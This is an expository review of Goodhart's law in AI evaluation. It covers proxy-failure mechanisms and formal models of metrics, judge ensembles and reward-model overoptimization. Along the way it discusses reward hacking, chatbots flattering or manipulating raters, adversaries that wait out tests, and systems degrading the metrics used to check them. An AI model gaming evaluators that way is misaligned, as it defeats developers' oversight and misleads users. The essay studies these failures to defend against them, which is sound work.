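# Multiple metrics, held-back tests and qualitative review as defenses against optimizing a single proxy

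## Why one metric fails, and the four defenses proposed

Developers of AI systems can rarely measure what they want from a system directly, so they measure something close to it, a *proxy*, and change the system to raise the proxy score. This often works well enough, but sometimes the score rises while the system gets no better at its job, or gets worse. Researchers commonly propose four defenses: reporting many metrics instead of one; keeping some tests hidden, or replacing them on a schedule; having experts and fieldworkers examine how the system behaves; and open-ended red-teaming, in which people hunt for failures without a fixed list of what to look for.

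A company that wants its chatbot to give helpful answers can't measure helpfulness directly, so it asks users to rate each answer and tunes the chatbot to earn higher ratings. Helpfulness is the goal and the average rating is the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) use *measure* for any rule that assigns a number to a state of the world, and *metric* for a measure that somebody uses to make decisions. The rating is a measure when the company only records it. It becomes a metric when a manager uses it to choose between two versions of the chatbot, and a *target* when engineers work to raise it. *Optimization pressure* is how hard they work to raise it. Picking the higher-rated of two versions applies a little pressure, while a long training run in which every update pushes the chatbot toward higher ratings applies a lot.

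The economist Charles Goodhart gave the general warning about targets in 1975, when he was writing about monetary policy. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) recount in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks had looked for quantities with a stable relationship to inflation and adopted them as targets, and that in most cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart claimed that a pattern seen in the data will usually break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." Most people know Goodhart's law in a later phrasing by Marilyn Strathern, who studied performance indicators in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is catchier but cruder, since some targets remain decent measures for a long time and how badly a target fails depends on the mechanism.

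### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The mildest, *regressional* Goodhart, occurs whenever a proxy is inexact. Suppose each rating M equals true helpfulness G plus random noise. The highest-rated answers then owe their ratings partly to luck, so they are less helpful than the ratings suggest. If helpfulness and noise follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer rated four points above average is expected to be only two points better than average. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give the example of drafting a basketball team on height alone. The players will probably be better than random people but worse than the coach expected from their height.

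In this simple case the top-rated answer is still the best bet, but that depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, M = G + noise, and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors instead follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal has, very large errors are common enough to fill the top of the ranking. Measure and goal then correlate negatively among the top scorers, so a higher score there tends to mean a worse answer.

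*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization moves a system into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so measured speed stops tracking storm damage at the top of the scale. A similar thing happens to a curve fitted over a narrow range, because terms too small to notice inside the range can dominate outside it. For the chatbot, suppose that warm answers in the original data also tended to be helpful. A chatbot trained to be extremely warm may agree with everything its users say, a kind of answer that hardly appeared in that data (OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 over this sort of flattery). Demski and Garrabrant stress that there is little warning, since the proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimization.

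In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does not improve the goal. For example, a teacher who alters grades raises them without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against a learned predictor of human preferences, gives a hypothetical example that closely fits the chatbot. Longer answers might be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A predictor trained on such answers may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

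*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, British officials in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras, though Manheim and Garrabrant call this history "supposed". In the chatbot company, the adversary could be a product team whose bonuses depend on ratings and who ask their friends for five stars. It could also be the model itself, if it were capable of manipulating its raters. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* probably did not capture this effect because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies, and the paper cautions that its results might not hold for stronger ones. Demski and Garrabrant add that an adversary can arise without anyone putting it there on purpose, because a search through a large enough space of possible strategies will find some that behave like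 one.

They also think the mechanisms tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization increases: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If that is right, a proxy that holds up under light optimization may still fail under stronger optimization. They discuss a bound that shows how stronger optimization can increase the error. Suppose ratings misstate the helpfulness of the untuned chatbot's answers by c on average. If the company picks at random from the top-rated fraction f of those answers, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all of the error is in that top fraction. The overestimate can reach ten times the average error for the top tenth of answers and a thousand times for the top thousandth.

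### Thomas and Uminsky's framework

Thomas and Uminsky make the best-known case for combining several defenses in AI. They recommend using multiple metrics without reducing them to a single score, combining the metrics with qualitative accounts, and involving a range of stakeholders, especially the people whom the system will affect most.

Their example is diversity at technology firms. The rate at which a firm hires people from under-represented groups is limited evidence, because a firm can hire many such people and then drive them out. So they would add promotion and retention rates, ownership shares and the number of harassment victims bound by non-disclosure agreements, and would still want to hear from the people who work there. They also want the people a metric affects to help design it from the start. In *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, the blog post that grew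 into the paper, Thomas (2019) justifies this by arguing that most teachers could surely have foreseen what would follow from judging teachers mainly by their pupils' test scores.

They rely on Likierman (2011) for the claim that a slate of metrics reduces gaming, as opposed to giving a fuller picture. That source, *The Five Traps of Performance Measurement*, is a reprint of a 2009 *Harvard Business Review* article. Likierman advises managers to diversify their metrics because "it's a lot harder to game several of them at once." The main example is the law firm Clifford Chance. In a memo leaked in 2002, its associates argued that pressure to bill hours had encouraged lawyers to pad them, and the firm replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring. Another example is the Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank, which measured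 performance over three time horizons.

Likierman does not report what happened next at either company, so his account doesn't show whether the padding stopped or whether lawyers learned to look like good mentors. The Clifford Chance example also combines multiple criteria with human judgment, since integrity and respect can't be counted and a colleague has to judge them. If the new scheme worked, that judgment might deserve as much credit as the number of criteria.

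Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, and they give plenty of evidence that single metrics cause harm. English hospitals under pressure to cut emergency waiting times made patients wait in queues of ambulances and turned stretchers in hallways into "beds". Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. Employees of the bank Wells Fargo, pushed to sell each customer more products, opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Essay-grading software gave good scores to computer-generated gibberish that contained sophisticated words. None of these case studies tests whether gaming fell after an organization adopted a slate of metrics, so the case for the remedy rests on plausibility and on Likierman's two examples.

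### What each defense could address

Reporting many metrics should help with regressional error. If several measures of helpfulness err independently, their errors partly cancel in the average. It can also help with causal failure, since padding an answer may win a higher rating but do nothing for a test of factual accuracy. Public benchmarks such as HELM apply this idea by reporting several metrics for each language model. Against an adversary, however, Likierman's claim needs a condition. Manheim (2023) argues in *Building less-flawed metrics* that extra metrics do little good if people can exploit all of them in the same way. Testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat on every test. A company could ask users to rate warmth, clarity and accuracy separately, but a flattering answer might raise all three ratings, and averaging them would not remove this *shared error*.

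Manheim gives another argument for breadth, which doesn't depend on noise. If a school is judged only on reading and arithmetic, art effectively has zero weight. Even a crude measure of time spent on art reduces the pressure to cut it.

Holding tests back covers two different practices. *Held-back items* are unseen questions that measure the same thing as a public test, and they catch a chatbot that has only memorized the public ones. They also correct some regressional optimism, because a version that got lucky on one set of questions is unlikely to be as lucky on the next. But any flaw in the test's design carries over to the new questions. A *held-back metric* is a different measure of the goal that the company keeps out of training and model selection, such as a phone call a week later to ask whether the chatbot's advice worked. It has a better chance of exposing causal and extremal failures,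 if its errors differ from those of the ratings. Secrecy also hinders adversaries for a while. Manheim expects secrecy to weaken as people collect rewards and infer what evaluators are measuring, and so prefers secret metrics that evaluators use once and then change. Metrics are rotated because of the same concern.

Qualitative review is meant to catch failures that no existing metric covers. Thomas and Uminsky quote the data scientist Chris Wiggins, who argues that because nobody can predict everything users will experience, nobody can predict which metrics would capture it. Someone who reads fifty of the chatbot's top-rated answers may well notice padding or flattery, so review is a natural check on causal and extremal failure. It is poorly suited to correcting regressional error, because a few reviewers can easily be noisier than thousands of ratings. It may also be unreliable against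 adversaries. Manheim notes that employees game human evaluators by "sucking up", and Demski and Garrabrant go further, saying they would not trust a person's judgment of proposals that a powerful process had optimized to look good to that person.

Red-teamers look for extremal and adversarial failures by pushing the chatbot into unusual situations before training or the public does. Manheim recommends a related practice, *pre-gaming*, in which designers imagine how they would cheat a metric before they adopt it. A red team's list of failures does not show how common they are, so it helps little with regressional failures. The harder problem is that an adversary has reason to wait until the tests are over, as Demski and Garrabrant point out.

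### Monitoring, release decisions and training

How well any of these measures holds up also depends on how the developer uses the result. For example, the developer can test the chatbot's factual accuracy every week and record the score without basing any decisions on it, so that the test only *monitors*. It can refuse to release any version that scores below 90%, so that the test *decides release*. Or it can feed the score into training, as a *training target*. The optimization pressure on the test differs greatly between these uses, even if the questions are identical.

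Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme helps explain why. Selecting among existing options is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal failure requires an intervention, meaning that somebody changes the system to move the metric. A company that chooses once among a few finished versions is only selecting, whereas training on the score intervenes thousands of times, in whatever direction raises the score.

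*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about tests for misaligned AI, illustrates the gap between selecting with a test and optimizing for it with the example of Bob, who is looking for a French speaker. If Bob asks passers-by to translate a phrase on the spot, the first to succeed probably speaks French. If he instead puts up a poster that gives the phrase in advance and promises a fortune to whoever first says it in French, the next passer-by looks up the translation, and passing the same test is no longer evidence of speaking French. The essay concedes that selection has limits too. If only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is just twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

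Developers should not necessarily keep every good measure out of training. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many proxies for alignment, and that some proxies do more good in training while others are more useful in reserve. What a developer leaves out of training affects how well it can measure alignment afterwards. If the chatbot company trains on its accuracy test, the chatbot may become more accurate, but the company loses the test as an independent check on accuracy.

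The boundaries between the three uses are also easy to cross. When a version fails the release test, engineers adjust it and try again, and after thirty rounds they have more or less trained on the test by hand. A measure meant for monitoring can also be put to another use. Manheim describes a phonics check for six-year-olds in British schools that researchers had developed to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but that soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

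### Disagreement about the goal

So far the company has known what it wanted and lacked only a way to measure it, but people often disagree about the goal itself. One user wants the chatbot to be blunt about a bad business plan, and another wants encouragement. A doctor may want it to send people to a clinic, while a patient without insurance wants an answer now. Manheim treats unclear or conflicting goals as a separate cause of metric failure, and notes that when goals are incompatible, there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of them. For example, people want schools to prepare children for jobs, feed their curiosity and make them informed citizens, and those aims compete.

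This gives a second reason to use several metrics, one that would hold even if nobody gamed them. An average rating settles the dispute in favor of whoever rates most often, even though nobody decided that it should. Separate figures for separate groups, or for bluntness and encouragement, at least keep the disagreement visible and open to argument. Involving stakeholders, as Thomas and Uminsky advise, gives the people affected a say in what counts as a good answer, which better statistics could not do.

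Combining the metrics into an aggregate score brings the difficulty back, because somebody has to choose the weights. Manheim says an aggregate can be an acceptable compromise between designers with conflicting aims, but warns that it can equally be incoherent. Representing more people's values does not make a set of metrics harder to game either, since a chatbot could score well with every group by telling each one what it wants to hear.

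## What formal models say about adding metrics

A new metric can help by covering a quality that the existing metrics leave out, or by measuring a quality they already cover but with different errors. Formal models usually treat these cases separately. Models of the first case describe where effort goes, and models of the second describe which errors a search will find.

### Qualities that no metric covers

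The standard model of omitted qualities comes from economics. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), an employer (the *principal*) wants several things from a worker (the *agent*), who divides effort among the tasks. The employer sees only noisy signals of the results and bases pay on them. The main example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. Teachers shift effort until the last hour on each task brings the same return, and an hour spent on curiosity brings no pay. If both tasks draw on a single pool of effort, even a small bonus for test results can lead teachers to stop encouraging curiosity.

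How much the school should pay for test results therefore depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose an extra unit of either kind of teaching is worth 1 to the school, the test has no noise, and teachers do some creative teaching without being paid for it. If the tasks don't affect each other, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula sets the best bonus at the full value of 1. If an extra unit of basic-skills teaching makes further creative teaching harder, but by half as much as an extra unit of creative teaching does, the best bonus is 0.5. If the tasks are perfect substitutes, it is zero. If the tasks help each other, so that an extra unit of basic-skills teaching makes creative teaching easier by that same amount, the best bonus rises to 1.5, because it encourages both.

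They also prove that it is sometimes best to pay no bonus. A homeowner hires a contractor whose attention to detail is essential but unmeasurable, while the completion date is easy to check. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the contractor neglect the details, so a fixed wage works better, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and will divide that work as the homeowner asks. An AI developer's closest equivalent is to monitor a metric without training on it. In the model, measuring the missing qualities also makes it safer to reward the others, which is a less obvious reason to measure them.

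Suppose a chatbot company cares equally about accuracy, clarity and candor (telling users what they would rather not hear). The chatbot has 9 units of effort, which it splits evenly among only the things the company measures. Each quality is worth the square root of the effort it receives, so each additional unit adds less. If the company measures only accuracy, all 9 units go there and the total value is 3.00. If it measures accuracy and clarity, each gets 4.5 units and the total is 4.24. Measuring all three gives 5.20, the most that 9 units can produce. But if the company measures accuracy, clarity and something worthless, such as answer length, a third of the effort goes into padding and the total is 3.46. This is still better than measuring accuracy alone, but the worthless metric cancels more than half of the gain from adding clarity.

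Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a general result of this kind for AI systems. They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to evaluation, and that it has a fixed budget of effort. They call these assumptions axioms and think no alignment researcher should deny them. The proof also needs assumptions that are more open to dispute. Each dimension must depend only on the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and the system must behave as if it maximized a weighted sum of the dimensions. A measured dimension has weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one has weight (1 − λ)w. Here w is the dimension's real value to the developer, r is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation rather than the developer's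 real goal drives the system's behavior.

Under these assumptions, every unmeasured quality gets less effort than it would in the ideal allocation, as long as every quality gets some effort in both. The proof is by contradiction. The ratio of the system's weight to the true weight is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. The system adds effort to each quality until its weighted return falls to a common level. If an unmeasured quality got more than its ideal share of effort, that level would have to be low enough for every other quality to get more than its ideal share too, and the total would exceed the budget.

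Their weights also apply to the example. A chatbot with λ = 1 optimizes only its score, like the one above, and a chatbot with λ = 0.5 gives equal weight to its score and the company's goals. The totals below assume that each measured quality earns a reward equal to its true worth and that the worthless metric earns as much as a real one.

| What the company measures | Total value, λ = 1 | Total value, λ = 0.5 |
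|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.00 | 4.90 |
| Accuracy and clarity | 4.24 | 5.00 |
| Accuracy, clarity and candor | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Accuracy, clarity and answer length | 3.46 | 4.74 |

Coverage matters much less for the chatbot that half shares the company's goals, because it never abandons the unmeasured qualities. But a bad metric can lower its total more than a good one raises it. Adding both clarity and length to the company's single metric lowers the total from 4.90 to 4.74.

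In the table, wider coverage and better-internalized goals look more like substitutes, since measuring clarity adds 1.24 for the chatbot that optimizes only its score and 0.10 for the other. This is reason to doubt Wang and Huang's claim that the two are complements, each making the other more valuable. Wang and Huang also claim that a system underinvests in any measured quality whose reward is below its true worth, which isn't true in general. If accuracy is the only measured quality and its reward is 10% too low, the half-aligned chatbot still puts 5.8 units into it instead of the ideal 3, because the other qualities earn no reward. Neither problem affects the proof about unmeasured qualities.

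A more serious objection is that work on a measured quality often improves unmeasured ones too. Wang and Huang concede that reasoning effort can improve both accuracy and coherence, but argue that some underinvestment in unmeasured qualities remains as long as the qualities are imperfectly correlated. That seems right, but the underinvestment could be small, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, tasks that help each other are a reason to reward the measured one more strongly.

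Wang and Huang also argue that metrics can't keep up with *agents*, meaning AI systems that use tools such as search engines and code interpreters. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (a way to do well or badly), and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools produce at least 55 dimensions and twenty produce 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions covered tends toward zero. But this count doesn't measure how much each dimension matters, and a developer who covers the twenty most important interactions may have covered most of the risk.

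They reject the reply that one overall score could cover everything, arguing that a single number carries only one dimension of feedback. This seems too quick, because the sum of three metrics is also a single number, and in the example it drew effort toward all three qualities. For training, the score needs to rise when each quality improves. But a developer who looks only at the sum can't see which quality has fallen.

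### When neglected qualities get used up

In the effort example, the worst that can happen to candor is that nobody works on it. In practice, an optimizer may also use up something that was there at the start, such as users' trust. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of loss. A person cares about L attributes of the world but gives a robot a proxy that includes only J of them, where J < L. Physical limits force trade-offs between attributes, so the robot can raise the ones in the proxy by lowering the others, each of which has a minimum level.

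Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As in the effort example, but with a larger budget, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The highest possible sum of the levels is 20, with every attribute at 5. If neglected attributes cannot fall below zero, fully optimizing the proxy gives a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which starts from a feed with high diversity and well-being, total value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the designers include in the proxy.

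Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. They also prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes overall value below any given level under two conditions. A missing attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every level of value, the achievable states at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. The guarantee fails without the second condition, which excludes worlds where endless losses on one attribute can be offset by endless gains on another, as when each dollar lost in one place always buys a dollar's worth of benefit elsewhere.

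The theorem looks much less favorable to adding metrics than the effort example did, because its conclusion is the same whether a proxy covers two or three of the four attributes the designers care about. The two results differ mostly because the theorem assumes that optimization can run indefinitely and that the missing attribute can fall very far. When effort is limited and neglecting an attribute does bounded damage, a broader proxy can still be much better.

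Simulations suggest that optimizing a proxy harder often, but far from always, ends up lowering the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimized imperfect rewards in grid mazes and other small decision problems, varying how far each proxy differed from the true reward and how hard they optimized it. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their proxies blended the true reward with a random one, so they did not specifically test proxies that omit important qualities.

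Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's more hopeful result is that a person who revises the proxy at regular intervals, based on how resources are currently allocated, can in theory produce value even under adversarial assumptions about the robot. To see why this might work in the effort example, suppose the company releases the 9 units in three batches of 3, each time rewarding only the quality that lags furthest behind. Every quality ends up with 3 units, for the full total of 5.20, although the company never rewarded more than one quality at once. However, the company still needs some evidence about qualities outside the current proxy to know which one is lagging. The chatbot must also be unable to undo its earlier work on accuracy once clarity becomes the target.

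### Errors that judges share

Now suppose the company has left nothing out, and five automated judges each score an answer's overall helpfulness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) splits each judge's score into the answer's true quality, an offset that is the same for every answer to a given question, and an error that varies from answer to answer. The offset may make all the scores too generous, but only the varying error can change which answer wins.

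If each of J judges has errors with variance s², and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the variance of the mean error is

s²(1/J + ((J − 1)/J)r).

If each judge's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J². When the errors are independent, r is zero and the variance is s²/J, so adding enough judges can make it arbitrarily small. When r is positive, the variance never falls below s²r, however many judges there are. Five judges with r = 0.65 have a variance of 0.72s², about the same as 1.4 independent judges would have.

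The variance describes the error on a typical answer, but an optimizer searches for unusual ones. The simplest case is *best-of-n selection*, in which a system draws K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If the tails of the mean error are no thicker than those of a normal distribution with variance v, the chance that a given candidate's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v). K candidates give K chances to exceed t, so the largest error is unlikely to be far above the value of t at which K times this bound equals 1, which is √(2v log K), with the natural logarithm. Afrin and Shihab prove that, apart from the offset, the winning score overstates the answer's quality by at most this amount on average.

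For 1,000 candidates, the bound is 3.72s with one judge and 1.66s with five independent judges. With five judges correlated at r = 0.65, it is 3.15s, so most of the benefit is lost. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would lower it only to 3.00s.

The same formula shows how much extra search cancels the benefit of extra judges. With five judges at r = 0.65, the bound returns to its single-judge level once the system searches about 15,000 candidates instead of 1,000, which somewhat more computing power would allow. If the five judges were independent, the system would have to search 10¹⁵ candidates, which best-of-n selection is unlikely ever to do.

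These figures are upper bounds on how misleading the winning score is, but an answer with a misleading score can still be good. Suppose true quality and judges' errors both follow normal distributions with spread s. The best of 1,000 answers according to one judge is then about 2.3s better than average. This rises to 2.5s with five judges whose errors correlate at r = 0.65, 3.0s with five independent judges, and 3.2s with a perfect judge. So when errors have thin tails, even one judge is useful under heavy selection, and several correlated judges are slightly better. Experiments, including Afrin and Shihab's own audit, are needed to determine how strongly the errors of real reward models correlate.

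### Why agreement proves little

A developer can't detect shared errors from the judges' disagreement alone. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement as the average squared distance between each judge's score and the panel's mean. If the judges have the same offsets, its expected value is s²((J − 1)/J)(1 − r). This and the variance of the mean error add up to s², so for judges of a given accuracy, more disagreement means less error in the average. But the developer doesn't know s², so low disagreement could mean that the judges are accurate or that they are inaccurate in the same way.

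They prove that no analysis of the scores can separate true quality from the judges' shared error without further assumptions. If five judges each give a flattering answer 7 out of 10, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 4 with each judge adding 3 points for flattery. In general, one can add any amount to the quality of each answer and subtract the same amount from every judge's error on it, as long as these amounts average to zero across answers. Every statistic computed from the scores, including the correlation between judges, stays the same, even though the shared error may be very different.

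The developer therefore needs either an *external anchor*, which is evidence about quality that does not come from the judges being checked, or a defensible assumption about how the judges' errors arise. The anchor might be an exact check of the answer for a mathematics question, or whether the user's problem went away for advice.

Anchors have errors too. Suppose the company's anchor is one trusted human rating that contains noise with variance τ². Subtracting the rating from each judge's score puts the same noise into every estimated error, so it looks exactly like an error that all the judges share, and it doesn't change how much they disagree. Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can remove this distortion, because noise that is independent between the anchors drops out when the company compares the errors estimated from each. The anchors' errors must also be independent of the judges'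 errors. An exact check and a human rating might come close to meeting these conditions, but two language models trained on similar data could easily share the mistakes that the comparison is supposed to reveal.

### Errors with heavy tails

The search bound fails if very large errors are too common. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x falls off like 1/x³, a power law. The largest error among K candidates then grows roughly with the cube root of K. Going from a thousand candidates to a million multiplies the largest error by about 10, but multiplies the bound for thin tails by only 1.4.

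*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* found that measure and goal can become negatively correlated among top scorers, and it also explains why. When a score is far higher than quality alone could produce, noise must have filled the gap. Power-law noise tends to overshoot by an amount proportional to that gap. The gap is larger for bad answers than for good ones, so among answers that clear a very high bar, the bad ones tend to score higher. If quality has an upper limit, the expected quality of the selected answers rises at first as selection gets stricter, then falls back to that of answers picked at random. With exponential noise, which has a thinner tail, expected quality levels off instead. If quality has a thicker tail than the noise, the measure gets better as selection gets stricter.

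The paper suggests a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed noise. If a measure's correlation with the goal is 0.9, using it to select anything narrower than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds fit cases where quality has an upper limit. In one of the paper's examples where goal and noise both follow power laws, the harm begins only around the top one in four million.

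Averaging helps less with heavy tails than with thin ones. If five independent judges have errors that follow the 1/x³ law, a large error in their mean usually comes from one judge being very wrong, and averaging divides that judge's error by five. This makes a mean error above a given high level about 25 times rarer than it would be with one judge. But the chance still falls off like 1/x³, so a long enough search still runs into the same kind of failure, but later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, leave the aggregation of several metrics to future work but expect it to be important.

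Their own results concern errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting on the measure keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation between goal and error. They call this outcome *benign*, although the measure and the goal eventually become uncorrelated among the top scorers. If the error varies more than the goal and tends to be largest for bad answers, their formula implies that selecting on the measure can lower the goal, even with normal distributions.

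Dependence between the error and the goal can do much more harm when errors are heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which low-quality outputs are the most likely to have huge positive errors, and optimizing the measure drives the goal to its minimum. A lighter tail makes the goal fall faster in this case, so tail thickness is not all that matters. The example is artificial and doesn't show how often this happens. A chatbot could plausibly show the same pattern, since an answer that manipulates its judges may be both very bad and very highly rated.

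### Mean, minimum or threshold

A developer with several metrics also has to decide how to combine them into a target. The mean is the obvious choice and is common in rankings built from many benchmarks, but a large gain on one metric can offset losses on the others. For example, an answer that gets 4 out of 10 from four judges and 10 from a fifth judge it has fooled has a mean of 5.2, which beats an honest answer that gets 5 from all five.

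Taking the minimum gives each answer the lowest score from any judge, so here the honest answer wins. A bad answer can get a high minimum only if every judge overrates it. With five independent judges whose errors follow the 1/x³ law, the chance that all five errors exceed x falls off like 1/x¹⁵, so the minimum has a much thinner tail of errors than the mean. This advantage depends on the judges' errors being independent. If all five judges overrate flattery by the same amount, the minimum is too high by that amount as well.

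A more general argument for optimizing the minimum score assumes that the developer has several candidate descriptions of the true goal and is confident that one of them is right. The lowest score among them can't be higher than the true score, so raising the lowest score raises a guaranteed floor for the true score. Karwowski and colleagues derive a training method with a similar aim, which maximizes the worst-case reward when the true reward is uncertain. The guarantee disappears if none of the candidates is right, which happens when all the metrics omit the same quality.

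Scoring by the minimum also lets any one bad metric block a good answer. An excellent answer that gets 9 from four judges and 4 from an erratic one loses to an answer that gets 5 from everyone. The harm can be greater when the target directs effort. In the effort example, suppose the company measures accuracy, clarity and answer length, and this time length is half as responsive to effort as the other two. A chatbot that maximizes the sum puts 1 of its 9 units of effort into length, and the total value is 4.00. A chatbot that maximizes the minimum has to put 6 units into length to keep its score equal to the other two, and the total value falls to 2.45.

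A threshold rule requires each metric to reach a set level and gives no credit beyond it. If the company requires accuracy and clarity to reach 1.5 each, the chatbot needs 4.5 units of effort to meet the thresholds and gains nothing by spending the other 4.5 on either quality. If it spends them on candor, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor would, the total is 5.12, close to the ideal 5.20, even though the company never measured candor. If it stops, the total is 3.00. The rule limits the damage from the metrics, but something else has to direct the remaining effort. Thresholds that are too low require very little effort, while thresholds set at the highest level the chatbot can reach on both qualities use up all of it, just as the sum did.

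Thresholds also limit search. If the company accepts the first answer that passes, that answer's expected error depends on the threshold, not on how many more candidates the system could have generated. Choosing the answer with the highest mean or minimum score rewards further search. But when good answers are rare, a system that keeps trying until an answer passes a threshold will eventually find one that passes by mistake, and adding thresholds does little to prevent mistakes that the metrics share.

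Stopping early works similarly, by limiting how hard the system optimizes. Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule that, in their setting, provably stops optimization before true reward starts to fall. Both this rule and a cautious threshold give up some possible improvement in exchange for that safety.

### When the optimizer adapts to the judges

Most of these results describe a system that draws candidates from a fixed source and picks among them. But training changes the source, because each update makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

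Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors meet two conditions at every step. Given the search's history, the next candidate's mean error must still average out to zero, and its tail must still be no thicker than before. A chatbot that has learned to flatter violates the first condition, because it produces answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab accept that their result doesn't cover training in which this condition can fail.

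The correlation between judges' errors can also change. Suppose it is 0.1 on ordinary answers, which gives five judges a bound of 1.97s for 1,000 candidates. If training moves the chatbot toward unusual answers on which the correlation is 0.9, the bound becomes 3.57s, nearly as bad as with a single judge. A developer who measured the correlation only before training would not detect this change.

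A deployed system can also change the people whose reactions are used to judge it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* simulates a recommendation algorithm whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have recently seen. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm was based on an accurate account of users' original tastes but too low an estimate of how quickly they drift. It correlated with the true goal at 0.8, which many developers would consider good. But the version it ranked highest scored 986 on that goal, while the best version scored 56,539. A second metric based on the same mistaken view of users would probably have led to the same choice.

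Wang and Huang's model of effort takes the evaluation as given, but they conjecture that above some level of capability, a system gains more by making its work harder to assess than by doing the work better. Adding metrics might then be self-defeating, if the system can degrade them faster than the developer can build them. They have not proved this, and their partial argument depends on a condition they have not verified in general. Even without such a strategy, longer and more intricate outputs are harder to check, so the same metrics may cover less of what matters as systems improve. A developer who trains against several judges therefore has to keep re-estimating the judges' errors on the system's current answers, using an anchor kept out of training.

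## Training experiments with several reward models and judges

To test predictions like these, researchers optimize a language model against a flawed score and check its answers with a better score. They usually use a stronger model instead of people to judge the answers, because tracking quality through a whole training run takes more human ratings than most researchers can afford.

### The gold-model design

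*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, introduced the design that later experiments followed. It studies *reward models*, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The team treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used this *gold* model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

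They compared best-of-n selection with *reinforcement learning*, which changes the language model itself through many small updates that make high-scoring answers more likely. To measure how far each method moved the model, they used KL divergence. It is zero if every answer is as probable as before, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the divergence and R is the change in gold score since the start, the results closely fit these curves:

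Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how much quality rises at first, and β determines how strongly it falls back. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall while the proxy score keeps climbing, and this fall is called *overoptimization*. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak.

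The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both improved gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, so in this range a more capable model did not exploit the proxy faster. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

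Independent, normally distributed noise could not have made quality fall, so Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart failure occurred.

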